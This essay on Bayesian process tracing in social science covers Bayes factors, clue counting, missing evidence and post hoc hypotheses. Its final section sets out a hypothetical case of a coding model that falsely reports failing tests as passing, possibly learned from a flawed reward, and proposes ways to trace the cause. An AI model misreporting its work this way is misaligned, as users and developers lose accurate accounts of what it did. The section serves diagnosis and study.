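Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, gave up the point-by-point argument and asked a single question: does the literature equip a reasonable scholar to analyze even the simplest case rigorously? She tried it on a murder that her opponents had used as an illustration. Either Adam killed the victim alone, or Bertrand did, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam did the killing. She gave the three hypotheses equal priors and judged the probability of three clues under each:

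| Clue | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Receipts put Bertrand at a restaurant out of town | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand left a voicemail asking the victim to deliver documents near the scene | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If we multiply down the columns, the plot between the two men comes out 12 times as probable as Adam acting alone and 1,092 times as probable as Bertrand acting alone. This gives the plot a probability of about 92 per cent.

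Zaks was unhappy with nearly every number. She gave the car evidence a probability of 0.1 under the second hypothesis by assuming that one in ten of Adam's trips is to that neighborhood, but he might live there. The receipts would be much less surprising if Bertrand had lent a friend his credit card to create an alibi. The voicemail could be a careless clue to a plot, or it could be about a routine errand unrelated to the murder.

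However, the doubt about the errand matters far more than the doubt about the credit card receipts. If we raise the probability of the receipts under "Bertrand alone" from 0.005 to 0.1, the plot is still about 55 times as probable as that hypothesis, and its lead over "Adam alone" doesn't change. But if Bertrand often sent the victim to that building, the voicemail might have a probability of 0.5 even if Adam acted alone, and the plot's lead over "Adam alone" would shrink from 12:1 to 1.2:1. So a detective should find out about the errand before worrying about the credit card. We can see this because she wrote the numbers down, which is the reason Bayesians give for using them. But she is also right that the 92 per cent is not a measurement of anything, since one plausible change brings it down to about 55 per cent.

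She also tried the analysis in words, as Bayesians often recommend, and liked it even less. Probabilities can be multiplied to combine several clues, but there is no procedure for combining "considerably more plausible" with "somewhat less expected". Comparing the hypotheses in words also tempted her to skip a step. It is easy to say that Adam's car fits Adam's guilt better than Bertrand's without first imagining that Bertrand did it and asking whether he might have chosen the place to frame Adam. Her new doubts about the verbal version are awkward for the Bayesians, because Bennett expects most researchers to use Bayesian reasoning informally.

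### Twelve clues and two Bayes factors

In the murder case, one person chose all the numbers, so there was no disagreement about them. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) imagine what happens when two people choose them. A researcher wants to explain why democracy broke down in an invented country. Her hypothesis is that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power to keep the left out of government. The rival hypothesis is that the country's institutions failed to stop him. Nine of her twelve clues favor the first hypothesis, including a secret memo setting out the elites' plan, and three favor the second.

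She judges that each ordinary clue is five times as likely under the hypothesis it favors, and that the memo is fifty times as likely under hers. If the clues are independent, the Bayes factor is

5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250.

A colleague reads the same twelve clues and agrees about which way each one points. But he thinks that the ordinary clues are only one and a half times as likely under the hypothesis they favor, and the memo only twice as likely. His Bayes factor is

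1.5⁸ × 2 × (1/1.5)³ ≈ 15.2.

Starting from even odds, she is 99.9994 per cent sure of the elite hypothesis and he is 94 per cent sure. The gap is much wider for a skeptical reader who had given the hypothesis one chance in a hundred. That reader would end up 99.9 per cent sure with her numbers and 13 per cent sure with his.

The gap between them comes mostly from the eleven ordinary clues, which account for a factor of about 410. The memo accounts for a factor of only 25, though it looks like the obvious thing to argue about. Modest disagreements about ordinary clues multiply, and few readers will challenge a researcher over whether a newspaper article deserves a 5 or a 1.5.

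### Counting clues instead of weighing them

The two colleagues do agree on the count, and López and colleagues build a Bayes factor from that. An earlier, simpler method by two of the three researchers shows the basic idea.

López and Bowers started from an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. His colleague Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and the story goes that she sorted them correctly. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing that. This chance, about 0.014, is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the rival explanation (here, guessing) is true. Fisher could calculate it because he had randomized the cups, which historians can't do with the events they study.

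Suppose a researcher has two interviews, and both support her hypothesis. If the rival is true, most of the evidence in existence should fit it, even if she missed that evidence. López and Bowers therefore imagine an urn that holds her two supporting clues and three that fit the rival, one more than the supporting clues. If she draws two at random, the probability that both support her is

2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10.

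They report this as a p-value of at most 0.10, because adding more rival clues to the urn would only lower it. With ten rival clues, it falls to 0.015.

But "at most" is true only if the urn holds no supporting clues besides the two she found. If it held 100 supporting clues and 101 that fit the rival, those that fit the rival would still be the majority, and she would draw two supporting ones nearly 25 per cent of the time. The assumption matters even more with more clues. For nine supporting clues out of twelve, the urn formula gives a p-value of about 0.002. But twelve clues drawn from a very large pool, split evenly between the hypotheses, would include nine or more supporting ones about 7 per cent of the time. A method meant to be cautious can therefore greatly overstate the evidence against the rival. A p-value is also not the probability that the rival is true, because it doesn't depend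 on how well the other hypothesis predicts the evidence.

The 2026 method avoids both problems. López and colleagues let θ be the share of all the clues the researcher could have found that favor her hypothesis. If each clue she finds is an independent draw from that pool, the probability of nine favorable clues out of twelve is

P(9 of 12 | θ) = 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³,

where 220 is the number of ways to choose which nine are favorable. The probability is 0.24 if θ is 0.7 and about 0.0015 if θ is 0.3.

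They take the elite hypothesis to imply that θ is more than one half, and the rival to imply that it is one half or less. Neither picks out a single value, so they average. Over all the values from one half to one, the average probability of nine out of twelve is 0.147, which becomes the top of the ratio. The bottom depends on how generous we are to the rival:

- For the worst-case Bayes factor, we put θ at exactly one half, the value that suits the rival best. The probability of the count is then 0.0537, and the Bayes factor is 0.147/0.0537, or about 2.7.
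- For the uniform-weights Bayes factor, we average over all the values from zero to one half, as we did for the elite hypothesis. The probability is 0.0071, and the Bayes factor is about 20.7.

Anyone can check these results without calculus. Thirteen coins can land in 2¹³, or 8,192, ways. Of these, 7,814 have at most nine heads and the other 378 have at least ten. The uniform-weights Bayes factor is 7,814/378 ≈ 20.67, and the worst-case one is 7,814/(13 × 220) ≈ 2.73.

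López and colleagues suggest setting the rival hypothesis aside only if the uniform-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1. Nine out of twelve just passes this test. Starting from even odds, the elite hypothesis then has a probability of about 95 per cent with uniform weights and 73 per cent in the worst case, both well short of the original researcher's near certainty.

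### What the count leaves out

Counting gives a decisive clue the same weight as a trivial one. Suppose eleven straws in the wind suggest that Maria got her job because of her certificate, and one letter shows that the firm offered her the job before she enrolled. The letter all but refutes the hypothesis, but the count still favors it eleven to one, which gives a Bayes factor of 584 with uniform weights and 52 in the worst case.

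López and colleagues allow for this by letting a researcher count one clue as several. If the secret memo counts as ten ordinary clues, the score becomes eighteen to three, and the two Bayes factors rise to 2,337 and 143. But the researcher has to choose the ten by judgment, and the method was supposed to avoid judged numbers.

Only one of the six published studies to which they apply the method has a smoking gun, and its result depends on how strong we judge that evidence to be. In it, Tommaso Pavone and Øyvind Stiansen argue that Norwegian policymakers reformed social benefits in 2019 to avoid being taken to court, not because they felt a legal obligation. Seven clues favor this explanation and four favor the rival, so the Bayes factors are only 4.16 and 0.83, and the study fails both parts of the rule. But one of the seven, the smoking gun, is a letter stating outright that the threat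 of court action was the reason. The study fails if the letter counts as four ordinary clues, but passes if it counts as five. Still, it is easier to debate whether such a letter is worth five ordinary clues than whether its likelihood ratio is 50 or 500.

The count also depends on what we treat as one clue, since a diary could count as one clue or forty. If the researcher split each of her twelve clues in two, the score would be eighteen to six, and the uniform-weights Bayes factor would rise from about 21 to about 136 with no new information.

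A more basic assumption is that most of the evidence supports the true explanation. That seems reasonable for a public controversy but much less so for a conspiracy, because plotters burn their letters while parliaments and courts publish their proceedings. Most of the surviving documents might therefore favor an institutional explanation even if a conspiracy caused the outcome.

The sensitivity analyses are more convincing than the Bayes factors themselves, because they make these weaknesses visible. The next table shows what happens to nine out of twelve when one assumption changes at a time:

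| Change | Uniform-weights Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| None | 20.67 |
| One of the nine favorable clues turns out to favor the rival | 6.5 |
| Every pair of clues has a correlation of 0.02 | 13.78 |
| Every pair of clues has a correlation of 0.30 | 2.21 |
| We expect plenty of evidence for both sides, whichever is right | 7.35 |
| We expect about three quarters of the evidence to favor whichever is right | 252.92 |
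| The memo counts as ten clues | 2,337 |

The last three rows are further judgments about the case. Even a method with no judged strengths gives a Bayes factor of anywhere from about 7 to about 250, depending on how one-sided we expected the evidence to be.

For selective search, López and colleagues calculate how much easier it would have to be to find favorable clues than unfavorable ones before the researcher could no longer set the rival explanation aside. In the invented example, the answer is only 1 per cent, a bias that an archivist who likes the researcher's theory could introduce by accident. If the memo counts as ten clues, favorable evidence would have to be 2.33 times as easy to find. In Sverrir Steinsson's study of how Wikipedia became a reliable source, all twelve agreed clues favor his explanation, and favorable evidence would have to be 5.49 times as easy to find. David Andersen's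 study of Scandinavian land reform has the same nine-to-three split as the invented example and is just as fragile.

None of this corrects a biased search, but it lets critics ask someone who knows the archive a specific question. The analysis of dependence is less complete because it assumes that every pair of clues is equally correlated, whereas real clues come in clusters, such as three quotations from one interview. It also gives no adjusted figure for the worst case.

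Even the direction of a clue is less settled than the example suggests. To code the six studies, López and colleagues used two AI agents, one told to read each author charitably and the other to be skeptical, and then checked the coding by hand. For Maayan Mor's study of whether voters or elites created a Catholic party in nineteenth-century Prussia, the agents coded 24 clues and agreed on the direction of only ten, eight favoring the voters and two the elites. The other fourteen were not counted. Because the agents had opposite instructions, this isn't a fair estimate of how often historians would disagree, but it suggests that readers may agree on the direction of less than half the clues.

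All six studies pass once the Norwegian letter gets extra weight. This is weak evidence for the method, because the clues come from articles written to argue for the winning explanations, and nobody has an independent way to check whether those explanations are right.

### Whether structured weighing improves judgment

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem and have taught a similar remedy for decades. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst makes a table of possible explanations and evidence, and marks whether each item of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. She then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from collecting support for the explanation she thought of first. The technique appears in official handbooks in the United States and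 Britain, although researchers had done little to test it before the agencies adopted it.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort on a task with a known correct answer. One group had recently been trained in ACH and used it for the task, while the other had neither the training nor a prescribed method. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities broke the rules of probability more, for instance by not adding up to 100 per cent. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up, and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by more than half.

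Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied how fifty analysts reasoned after being randomly assigned to use ACH or not. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent. The article apparently re-examines the same experiment, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence. In separate work, Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

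Unlike the evidence in a tidy laboratory task, real intelligence may also come from unreliable sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence that varied in source reliability and content credibility. Participants who used ACH made no more coherent probability judgments than those who used no technique.

These results don't refute Bayesian process tracing, because ACH is closer to counting the clues for and against each hypothesis than to weighing them. Its users don't have to estimate how likely a clue is under each hypothesis, and its table has no place for priors. In the experiment with the fifty analysts, some hypotheses were much more probable than others from the start, so even a perfect user of ACH could have missed the correct answer. The experiments also used short, self-contained problems, while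 a historian may spend years with her evidence. But ACH did not do well when tested, even though it had a sensible rationale, wide official support and a plausible account of which bias it would correct. The case for judged likelihood ratios rests mostly on the same things.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how reliably process tracers judge probabilities. The workshop exercise on President Pérez did not show whether the participants would have agreed on a likelihood ratio, or whether their views would have moved differently without Bayesian training. No published experiment seems to have given several trained process tracers the same evidence and measured how closely their probability estimates matched.

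### An experiment that could settle it

Testing whether judged probabilities add rigor would require cases in which somebody knows the answer. Historians could use episodes that a later release of secret documents has largely resolved, and give participants only what was available before the release. Since participants may recognize a famous crisis, the test should also include obscure or invented cases. It could also use AI models in which engineers have implanted a behavior, because the engineers know how they did it.

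The experimenters would randomly assign researchers to weigh the same files in one of three ways: in ordinary prose, with judged likelihood ratios, or by counting clues. Each group should get the same hours of training, because several days of careful thought about evidence might help people whatever the method. Everyone would finish by giving a probability for each hypothesis. Half would receive the clues in reverse order, to test whether order makes no difference in practice.

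Agreement would not be enough, because a method can teach everyone to make the same mistake. The experimenters would also have to check whether explanations that participants called 90 per cent probable were correct about nine times in ten. If the group using likelihood ratios did no better than the prose group on either measure, Zaks would have good grounds for her moratorium. If its members agreed more closely but were no more accurate, the numbers would add the appearance of rigor. If they were more accurate, the Bayesians could reasonably say that the training was worthwhile, even if two members still gave the same clue likelihood ratios of 5 and 1.5.

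Such an experiment could test the colleague's 94 per cent with a few hundred judgments, because about six in every hundred should turn out wrong. It could not test odds of 156,250 to 1, because nobody will ever have enough resolved cases to tell whether claims made with that much confidence are wrong once in 156,000 times or once in twenty.

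## Overlapping causes, missing evidence and hypotheses formed afterwards

Two researchers can agree on how likely each clue is and still reach different conclusions. One may treat two explanations as competitors while the other thinks both are true. They may also disagree about what an empty file means, or one may distrust an explanation because the other thought of it only after reading the evidence.

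### When more than one cause was at work

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argued that explanations which exclude one another are "exceedingly rare" in social science, although the existing guidance on process tracing covered only those. She distinguished four relations between rivals. Congruent hypotheses work together to bring about the outcome, and an inclusive hypothesis extends another one. Coincident hypotheses, as the name suggests, are true side by side. Maria's job can illustrate all four:

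| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | The firm chose Maria before she enrolled, or it chose her after she finished |
| Coincident | Her certificate and her experience each earned her points |
| Congruent | The certificate got her an interview, and her experience got her through it |
| Inclusive | The certificate mattered, or it mattered because the state pays firms to hire people who have one |

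The relation between two possible causes affects how we should read a clue. A note praising Maria's experience would be evidence against the certificate having mattered if only one of the two could have, but otherwise it may not be.

Zaks applied her categories to Kenneth Schultz's study of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when British and French forces faced each other on the upper Nile and France backed down. Schultz argued that Britain's open politics showed the French that it was willing to fight. But France may also have backed down because Britain had the stronger navy, and both explanations can be true. Zaks found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she considered how the rival explanations were related.

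Bennett and colleagues prefer to keep the overlapping causes and rewrite the hypotheses so that only one can be true. In the murder case, "Adam was involved" and "Bertrand was involved" can both be true, so the rewritten hypotheses are that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, or that the two plotted together.

Zaks's figures show the benefit. After the clues, the probability of the plot is 92.2 per cent, of Adam acting alone 7.7 per cent, and of Bertrand acting alone 0.1 per cent. We can add these to get the probabilities of the overlapping claims, which are 99.9 per cent that Adam was involved and 92.3 per cent that Bertrand was. If we had compared those two claims directly, the odds would have moved only from 1:1 to 1.08:1, as if we had learned almost nothing from the clues.

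Bennett and colleagues accept that the rules of probability allow overlapping hypotheses, but they find them awkward to use. If A and B are the two men's involvement and at least one of them was involved, the probability of the evidence is

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(B) × P(E | B) − P(A and B) × P(E | A and B).

Calculating the last term requires the probability of the plot and the probability of the evidence if there was a plot. So a researcher who keeps the overlapping hypotheses still has to consider the combined hypothesis.

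They also criticize a rule that Zaks proposed for congruent hypotheses. If a clue has a probability of 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another, her rule gives it a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8, when both are true. This makes sense if each cause has its own separate chance of producing the clue. But if the second hypothesis contains the first, believing both is the same as believing the second, and the probability should be 0.6. Collier lists inclusive and congruent as separate relations in his summary of her work, so she may not have intended the rule for this case. Even so, researchers would need a reason to think the two chances are separate before using the rule.

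Political causes can combine in more ways than two murderers. Bennett and colleagues take an example from Dan Slater's research on mass protest against dictatorships in Southeast Asia. One possible cause is opposition from religious and nationalist leaders who are independent of the regime, and another is a stolen election. They write five hypotheses, which differ in when they lead us to expect mass protest:

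| Hypothesis | Leaders only | Stolen election only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders are the central cause | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Stolen elections are the central cause | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Protest needs both | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Protest needs the leaders, and a stolen election helps them | Likely | Unlikely | Even more likely |
| Each contributes separately | More likely than with neither | More likely than with neither | Most likely |

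In a country with both causes, mass protest fits all five hypotheses. To choose among them, a researcher would need evidence about the protests themselves, such as whether crowds gathered when officials announced the result or only after the clergy spoke.

Bennett and colleagues advise starting with the simple hypotheses and adding combinations if the simple ones don't seem to explain the evidence. This saves work but can mislead. If a detective in the murder case considers only "Adam alone" and "Bertrand alone", the same three clues make her 99 per cent sure that Adam acted alone. Once she adds the hypothesis that the two men plotted together, the probability that Adam acted alone falls below 8 per cent.

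Zaks doubts that rewriting the hypotheses solves the problem. She says many scholars claim only that some cause "matters, too". Bennett and colleagues reply that this is too vague to test, since it doesn't say how much the cause matters or how it works with the others. But even "Adam alone" is vague. Adam might have met the victim by chance, or he might have waited at the building because he knew Bertrand regularly sent the victim on this errand. Bertrand is innocent in both versions, but his voicemail is much less surprising in the second. A careful detective would split the hypothesis again, and there is no rule for when to stop. Historians also seldom have a detective's short list of suspects.

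Rohlfing has written about the same difficulty, which he calls theoretically non-exclusive hypotheses. His earlier warning about adding "only" to a hypothesis also applies to "alone". On Zaks's figures, the car and the restaurant receipts are just as likely if Adam acted alone as if Bertrand helped him. Only the voicemail helps us choose between those two hypotheses, however we word them.

I think Bennett and colleagues are right about the calculation, and Zaks is right that much of the difficulty comes before it. To find out how much this matters, two researchers could work separately from the same file, each writing a list of exclusive hypotheses and then adding up the probabilities to find how likely each cause was to have mattered. If they agreed despite having different lists, the rewriting would be mostly a formality. If their answers depended heavily on the list, researchers would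 need to defend the list as carefully as the likelihoods.

### When a missing clue counts

In Doyle's "Silver Blaze", nobody heard the dog bark, which suggests that the intruder was not a stranger. The dog would probably have barked at a stranger, and the two lads sleeping in the loft above might have heard it. But both were sound sleepers and could have slept through the barking, which weakens the clue.

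Bennett and Checkel give the example of feeling in a pocket for change. If we find none, we can be almost certain that there is none, because coins are hard to miss. Finding no record of a conversation in a government archive is weaker evidence that it never took place, because the minister may not have written it down, a clerk may have thrown the record away, or the researcher may have opened the wrong box.

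For a researcher to have a clue, the event must have left it, it must have survived, and she must have found it. Let L₁ be the probability that the event left the clue if H₁ is true. Let K₁ be the probability that the clue was kept if it was left, and F₁ the probability that she finds it if it was kept. The probability of finding the clue under H₁ is then L₁ × K₁ × F₁. If she looks and doesn't find it, she should multiply the odds on H₁ against H₂ by

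(1 − L₁K₁F₁) / (1 − L₂K₂F₂).

Suppose a prime minister went to war either to win an election (H₁) or to honor a treaty (H₂). We look for a memo about how the war would affect the vote. We assume the probability that such a memo was written is 0.8 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, since an official might have written one routinely. In a good archive, the memo has a 0.9 chance of surviving, and we have a 0.9 chance of finding it if it does. In a poor archive, both chances are 0.3. In the third row, we assume that the archive is good but that a prime minister who fought for votes would have had the memo burned, which reduces its chance of survival under H₁ to 0.05. We start with even odds between H₁ and H₂.

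| Situation | Chance of finding the memo under H₁ | Chance under H₂ | Probability of H₁ if we find it | Probability of H₁ if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good archive | 0.648 | 0.081 | 89% | 28% |
| Poor archive | 0.072 | 0.009 | 89% | 48% |
| Selective burning | 0.036 | 0.081 | 31% | 51% |

Finding the memo is equally strong evidence in the good archive and the poor one, because the chance that it survived and was found is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out. Its absence matters only in the good archive. If records were burned selectively, finding the memo counts against the election motive, since a memo that survived is more likely to be the routine kind.

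The last row also shows why an empty archive is weak evidence of a cover-up. Failing to find the memo raises the probability of H₁ only from 50 per cent to 51. Even if the prime minister were certain to have burned everything, it would rise only to 52, because we would probably have found no memo under H₂ either. Someone who claims that missing papers prove a conspiracy needs to show that an innocent government would have left those papers behind.

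Bennett and Checkel distinguish evidence that contradicts a hypothesis from unavailable evidence, which they say limits how confident we can be. If the relevant archive is closed, we learn nothing from it, so we should base the odds of the hypothesis on the other evidence. But we also can't run what might have been the hardest test.

The philosopher Carol Cleland is more optimistic about learning from traces. In work from the early 2000s on sciences such as geology and palaeontology, she drew on David Lewis's idea that an event usually leaves many more traces than we need to infer that it happened. When a ball breaks a window, a few pieces of the scattered glass are enough to show that the window broke, and somebody who wanted to hide it would have to pick up every splinter. Predicting the break is harder, because one overlooked condition, such as a closed shutter, could have prevented it.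 Cleland argued that historical scientists can therefore look for a smoking gun among the surviving traces. Unusual amounts of iridium and grains of shocked quartz, for instance, helped persuade geologists that an asteroid struck the Earth at the end of the age of the dinosaurs.

Critics reply that information about the past is also lost over time. The philosopher Derek Turner gave the colors of dinosaurs as an example of something fossils were unlikely to preserve. In 2010 palaeontologists used traces of pigment structures in fossil feathers to reconstruct some of those colors, so it is risky to declare a trace lost for good. But Turner's general objection still holds, because many traces help only if they don't all disappear together. If an event leaves fifty traces and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of surviving, the chance that at least three survive is about 89 per cent. If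 all fifty are papers in one building that has a one-in-ten chance of escaping fire, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

Human beings make the problem worse because, unlike erosion, they know which traces to destroy. A minister may well shred the most incriminating letter first. Motives are also harder to recover than events. A war leaves many traces, but most of them would be the same whether the prime minister wanted votes or to keep a promise. Cleland's argument helps with motives only when, as Wang argues, different causes leave different features in the outcome.

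Historians can sometimes measure how selective the losses were. Many offices kept a numbered register of their letters. If the register survives, a researcher can count how many of the listed letters remain, and check whether letters on embarrassing subjects are missing more often than letters on routine ones, such as coal deliveries. She can also look for copies that recipients kept. If the losses look random, she can treat the remaining papers much as Cleland would treat broken glass. If the losses are concentrated in the weeks before the war, she should use a lower value of K for any hypothesis under which the government had something to hide.

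### When the evidence suggested the explanation

A researcher might find a strange letter, think of an explanation for it, and then cite the letter as support. This looks circular, since she would never have proposed an explanation that didn't fit the letter. King, Keohane and Verba advised researchers not to narrow a theory to fit their data without collecting new data to test the revised version.

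Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science*, reject this advice for Bayesian work. The researcher may already have seen the clue, as long as the prior probability leaves it out. The inference then depends on how likely the clue is under each hypothesis. They imagine a colleague who knew of every hypothesis from the start but had not seen the evidence. She would assess the same likelihoods, so she should reach the same conclusion. Physicists likewise counted facts about light and atoms as support for quantum mechanics, although they had known those facts before they developed the theory.

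The main example comes from Marcus Kurtz's research on why Peru never built an effective state. One explanation is that income from minerals made taxation unnecessary. Another is that states grow strong by preparing for war, and Peru had too little need to do so. But Peru faced persistent military threats, which counts strongly against the second explanation. We then learn that when Chile invaded, Peruvian landowners worried more about controlling their semi-servile peasants than about defending the country. The mayor of Lima openly hoped for a quick Chilean occupation. This suggests a third explanation, that landowners resisted a strong central state because they feared it would leave them more exposed to peasant revolts.

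Fairfield and Charman argue in words that the third explanation comes out ahead, even though the landowners' behavior inspired it. Their conclusion depends on how much more likely that behavior is under the third explanation than under the mineral explanation, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the third explanation starts out one third as probable as the mineral explanation, and the earlier facts favor minerals by 2 to 1. If the landowners' behavior is 50 times as likely under the third explanation, it ends up ahead by about 8 to 1. If a critic thinks the behavior is only 5 times as likely, the mineral explanation stays slightly ahead. The researcher may not be the best person to judge this ratio, because the behavior gave her the idea.

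The Occam penalty is meant to guard against explanations that are too closely tailored to the facts. For example, suppose you are at a party, a stranger offers you a shuffled deck, and the card you pick is the six of spades. The probability of that draw is 1/52 with an ordinary deck and 1 with a trick deck that forces the six of spades. But before the draw you had no reason to suspect that card over any other, so the prior probability of a trick deck has to be divided equally among 52 hypotheses, one for each card. This penalty of 1/52 exactly cancels the better fit, so the draw gives you no more reason to suspect a trick. If the stranger reshuffles and you draw the six of spades again, the odds on a trick rise 52-fold, because you already had the six-of-spades hypothesis before the second draw.

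Fairfield and Charman therefore distinguish a post hoc hypothesis, which somebody thought of after seeing the evidence, from an ad hoc one, which is arbitrary or needlessly complicated. They consider the landowner explanation post hoc but not ad hoc. It is about as simple as its rivals, and Barrington Moore had already linked similar farming systems to other political outcomes.

This is a good defense of that explanation, but the card example makes the general problem look easier than it is. We know how many cards are in a deck, but not how many other simple explanations the researcher would have been equally ready to propose if the archive had contained letters about quarrelling bishops or rival provinces. If there were ten, a penalty of one tenth might be fairer than one third, and the lead of 8 to 1 would shrink to 2.5 to 1.

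The usual alternative is to write down the expected clues before looking for them. This makes it harder to reclassify a failed hoop test as a straw in the wind afterwards, and it leaves a record of clues the researcher looked for and didn't find. In a 2015 proposal for a registry of political science studies, Bowers, Humphreys, Jacobs and three others gave the example of a government that cut taxes. If it did so to stimulate demand, as the economist John Maynard Keynes recommended, the cabinet's records should mention that aim prominently.

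Fairfield and Charman object that a mention of Keynes could mean many different things. The finance minister might use Keynes's argument to explain the cut, or a colleague might mention Keynes and set off jokes about him. Both would match the prediction, but the jokes would be very surprising if the cabinet believed in the policy. Fairfield and Charman also worry that a researcher who knows in advance which clues would help her favorite hypothesis will look harder for them. They note that one retracted study had a registered plan, but critics exposed the fraud by examining the article and its data.

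The joke shows that researchers can't fix all their likelihoods in advance, but a rough prediction is still useful. For example, a full set of cabinet records with no mention of stimulus would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The fraud is also a poor test of advance plans, because their main use is to keep honest people from fooling themselves.

Bennett and Checkel take a middle position on revised hypotheses, arguing that the more a researcher changes a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions. For example, the claim about Florida in 2000 survived only as a claim about misinformation earlier in the evening. Someone who wants to rescue the claim should check whether turnout in the Panhandle fell more sharply in the last hour of voting than it had in previous elections, as the new version implies.

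We could test whether the order of discovery matters in practice by giving other researchers the hypotheses and the clues without telling them which clue inspired which hypothesis. If they gave the inspiring clues about the same weight as the original researchers did, Fairfield and Charman could say that the history of an idea makes little difference. If the original researchers regularly gave those clues more weight, Fairfield and Charman's critics would have good reason to ask for new evidence.

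### Which remedy fits which error

Some of these remedies are useless against the wrong error:

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Treating two compatible causes as competitors | List the ways they could have worked together as separate hypotheses |
| Reading too much into an empty file | Estimate the chances that the clue was left, kept and found |
| Tailoring an explanation to accidental details | Lower its prior to allow for similar explanations that would have fitted other details |
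| Overrating the clue that inspired the explanation | Ask someone who doesn't know its history to weigh it, and look for new clues |
| Changing a test after seeing the result | Write down the test and its consequences beforehand |
| Searching harder for favorable evidence | Record every search, including those that found nothing |
| Hiding or inventing evidence | Let other researchers examine the documents |

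Registering a plan in advance, for example, doesn't make an elaborate explanation more plausible, since a researcher can register a far-fetched story as easily as a sensible one. New evidence won't help a researcher who has wrongly assumed that Maria's certificate and her experience are competing explanations. The researcher could find ten more letters praising Maria's experience and become more certain each time that the certificate played no part.

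## Applying the tests to a training run's checkpoints and logs

Suppose a coding model has begun to tell users that its tests passed when they failed, and its developers want to know how this training run led to that behavior. They have saved checkpoints, a training log and the training data. The procedure below combines the methods from earlier sections and applies them to these records. It is a proposal, not an established practice. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) explicitly applies process tracing to AI systems, but it follows the steps from prompt to answer within logged dialogues and doesn't examine how a model was trained.

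Debugging is the closest existing practice to process tracing. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes a three-month training project in which AI agents searched the records for the causes of anything odd. When someone asked an early version of the model for a dinner recommendation, it wrote a multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and answered that instead. The agents searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data and traced the question to a collection with many poorly filtered examples of it.

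The team also recorded the causes it had ruled out, which many historians don't do. But the report doesn't describe anyone listing rival explanations before the search, or asking how likely a clue would be if the favored explanation were false. Process tracing would add both steps. The developers would first measure the behavior, then list the rival explanations and write down what each one predicts before opening the logs.

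### Measuring the behavior on every checkpoint

The developers first need a behavior they can count. They could choose 300 programming tasks whose tests cannot pass, give the model each task, and count the final messages that claim success. Impossible tasks are better than ordinary ones because a more capable model fails fewer ordinary tasks, so it could make fewer false reports even if it had become no more honest. Other behaviors are easier to count, such as mentions of goblins, a real case that the next section discusses.

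They then evaluate every checkpoint with the same tasks, instructions, sampling settings and scoring script. If there are too few tasks, a checkpoint that sometimes makes false reports may show none by chance. If it makes them 2 per cent of the time, the probability of seeing none in 50 tasks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 300 tasks it is about 0.2 per cent.

Checkpoints from pretraining are harder to test. A model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions can't run tests or report on them, so it will look clean whatever it has absorbed from its data. *No Second Run* dealt with a similar problem in measuring ability by giving each checkpoint the same small course of fine-tuning before testing it. Between steps 159,000 and 210,000, the model's average score without this fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average with it rose from 66.22 to 66.83. The differences are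 small, and the two averages come from different sets of benchmarks, but the results suggest that testing a raw checkpoint can miss what the model learned in pretraining.

The same method could bring out a tendency towards false reports. The developers would have to make sure that the extra examples didn't create the tendency, perhaps by giving them to an unrelated model and checking that it stayed honest.

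### Six rival explanations

The next table lists the main places to look, and what the developers should expect to find in each case.

| Rival | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Flawed reward | The behavior rises after the reward comes into use, and the scoring procedure gives false reports higher scores than honest ones |
| Fine-tuning data | The behavior is present as soon as fine-tuning ends, and the example answers claim success without evidence |
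| Pretraining data | Checkpoints from the end of pretraining show the behavior once they can follow instructions |
| Interaction of stages | One stage makes the behavior possible and a later one makes it common; neither would have been enough alone |
| Software or hardware fault | The computation differed from what the settings specified |
| Changed prompt or evaluation | Old checkpoints show the behavior just as often when tested with today's prompt and scoring |

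Several of these could be true at once, so the developers should ask what first made false reports common in this run and treat a combination of them as a separate hypothesis.

An interaction between training stages is the hardest cause to test from records. The fine-tuning examples may have taught the model to end each task with a confident summary, and the reward may then have favored summaries that claimed success. Checkpoints from before the reward was applied would not show the behavior, just as they wouldn't if the reward alone had caused it. To distinguish the two explanations, the developers would probably have to train the model again with different fine-tuning examples.

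The developers should write down their predictions before they read the logs, because a training log is so large that it contains something to support almost any explanation. The project in *No Second Run* went through more than 130 versions of its software and had 106 fields of settings. With that many changes, some will occur close to any given rise by coincidence.

### The clues and the tests they supply

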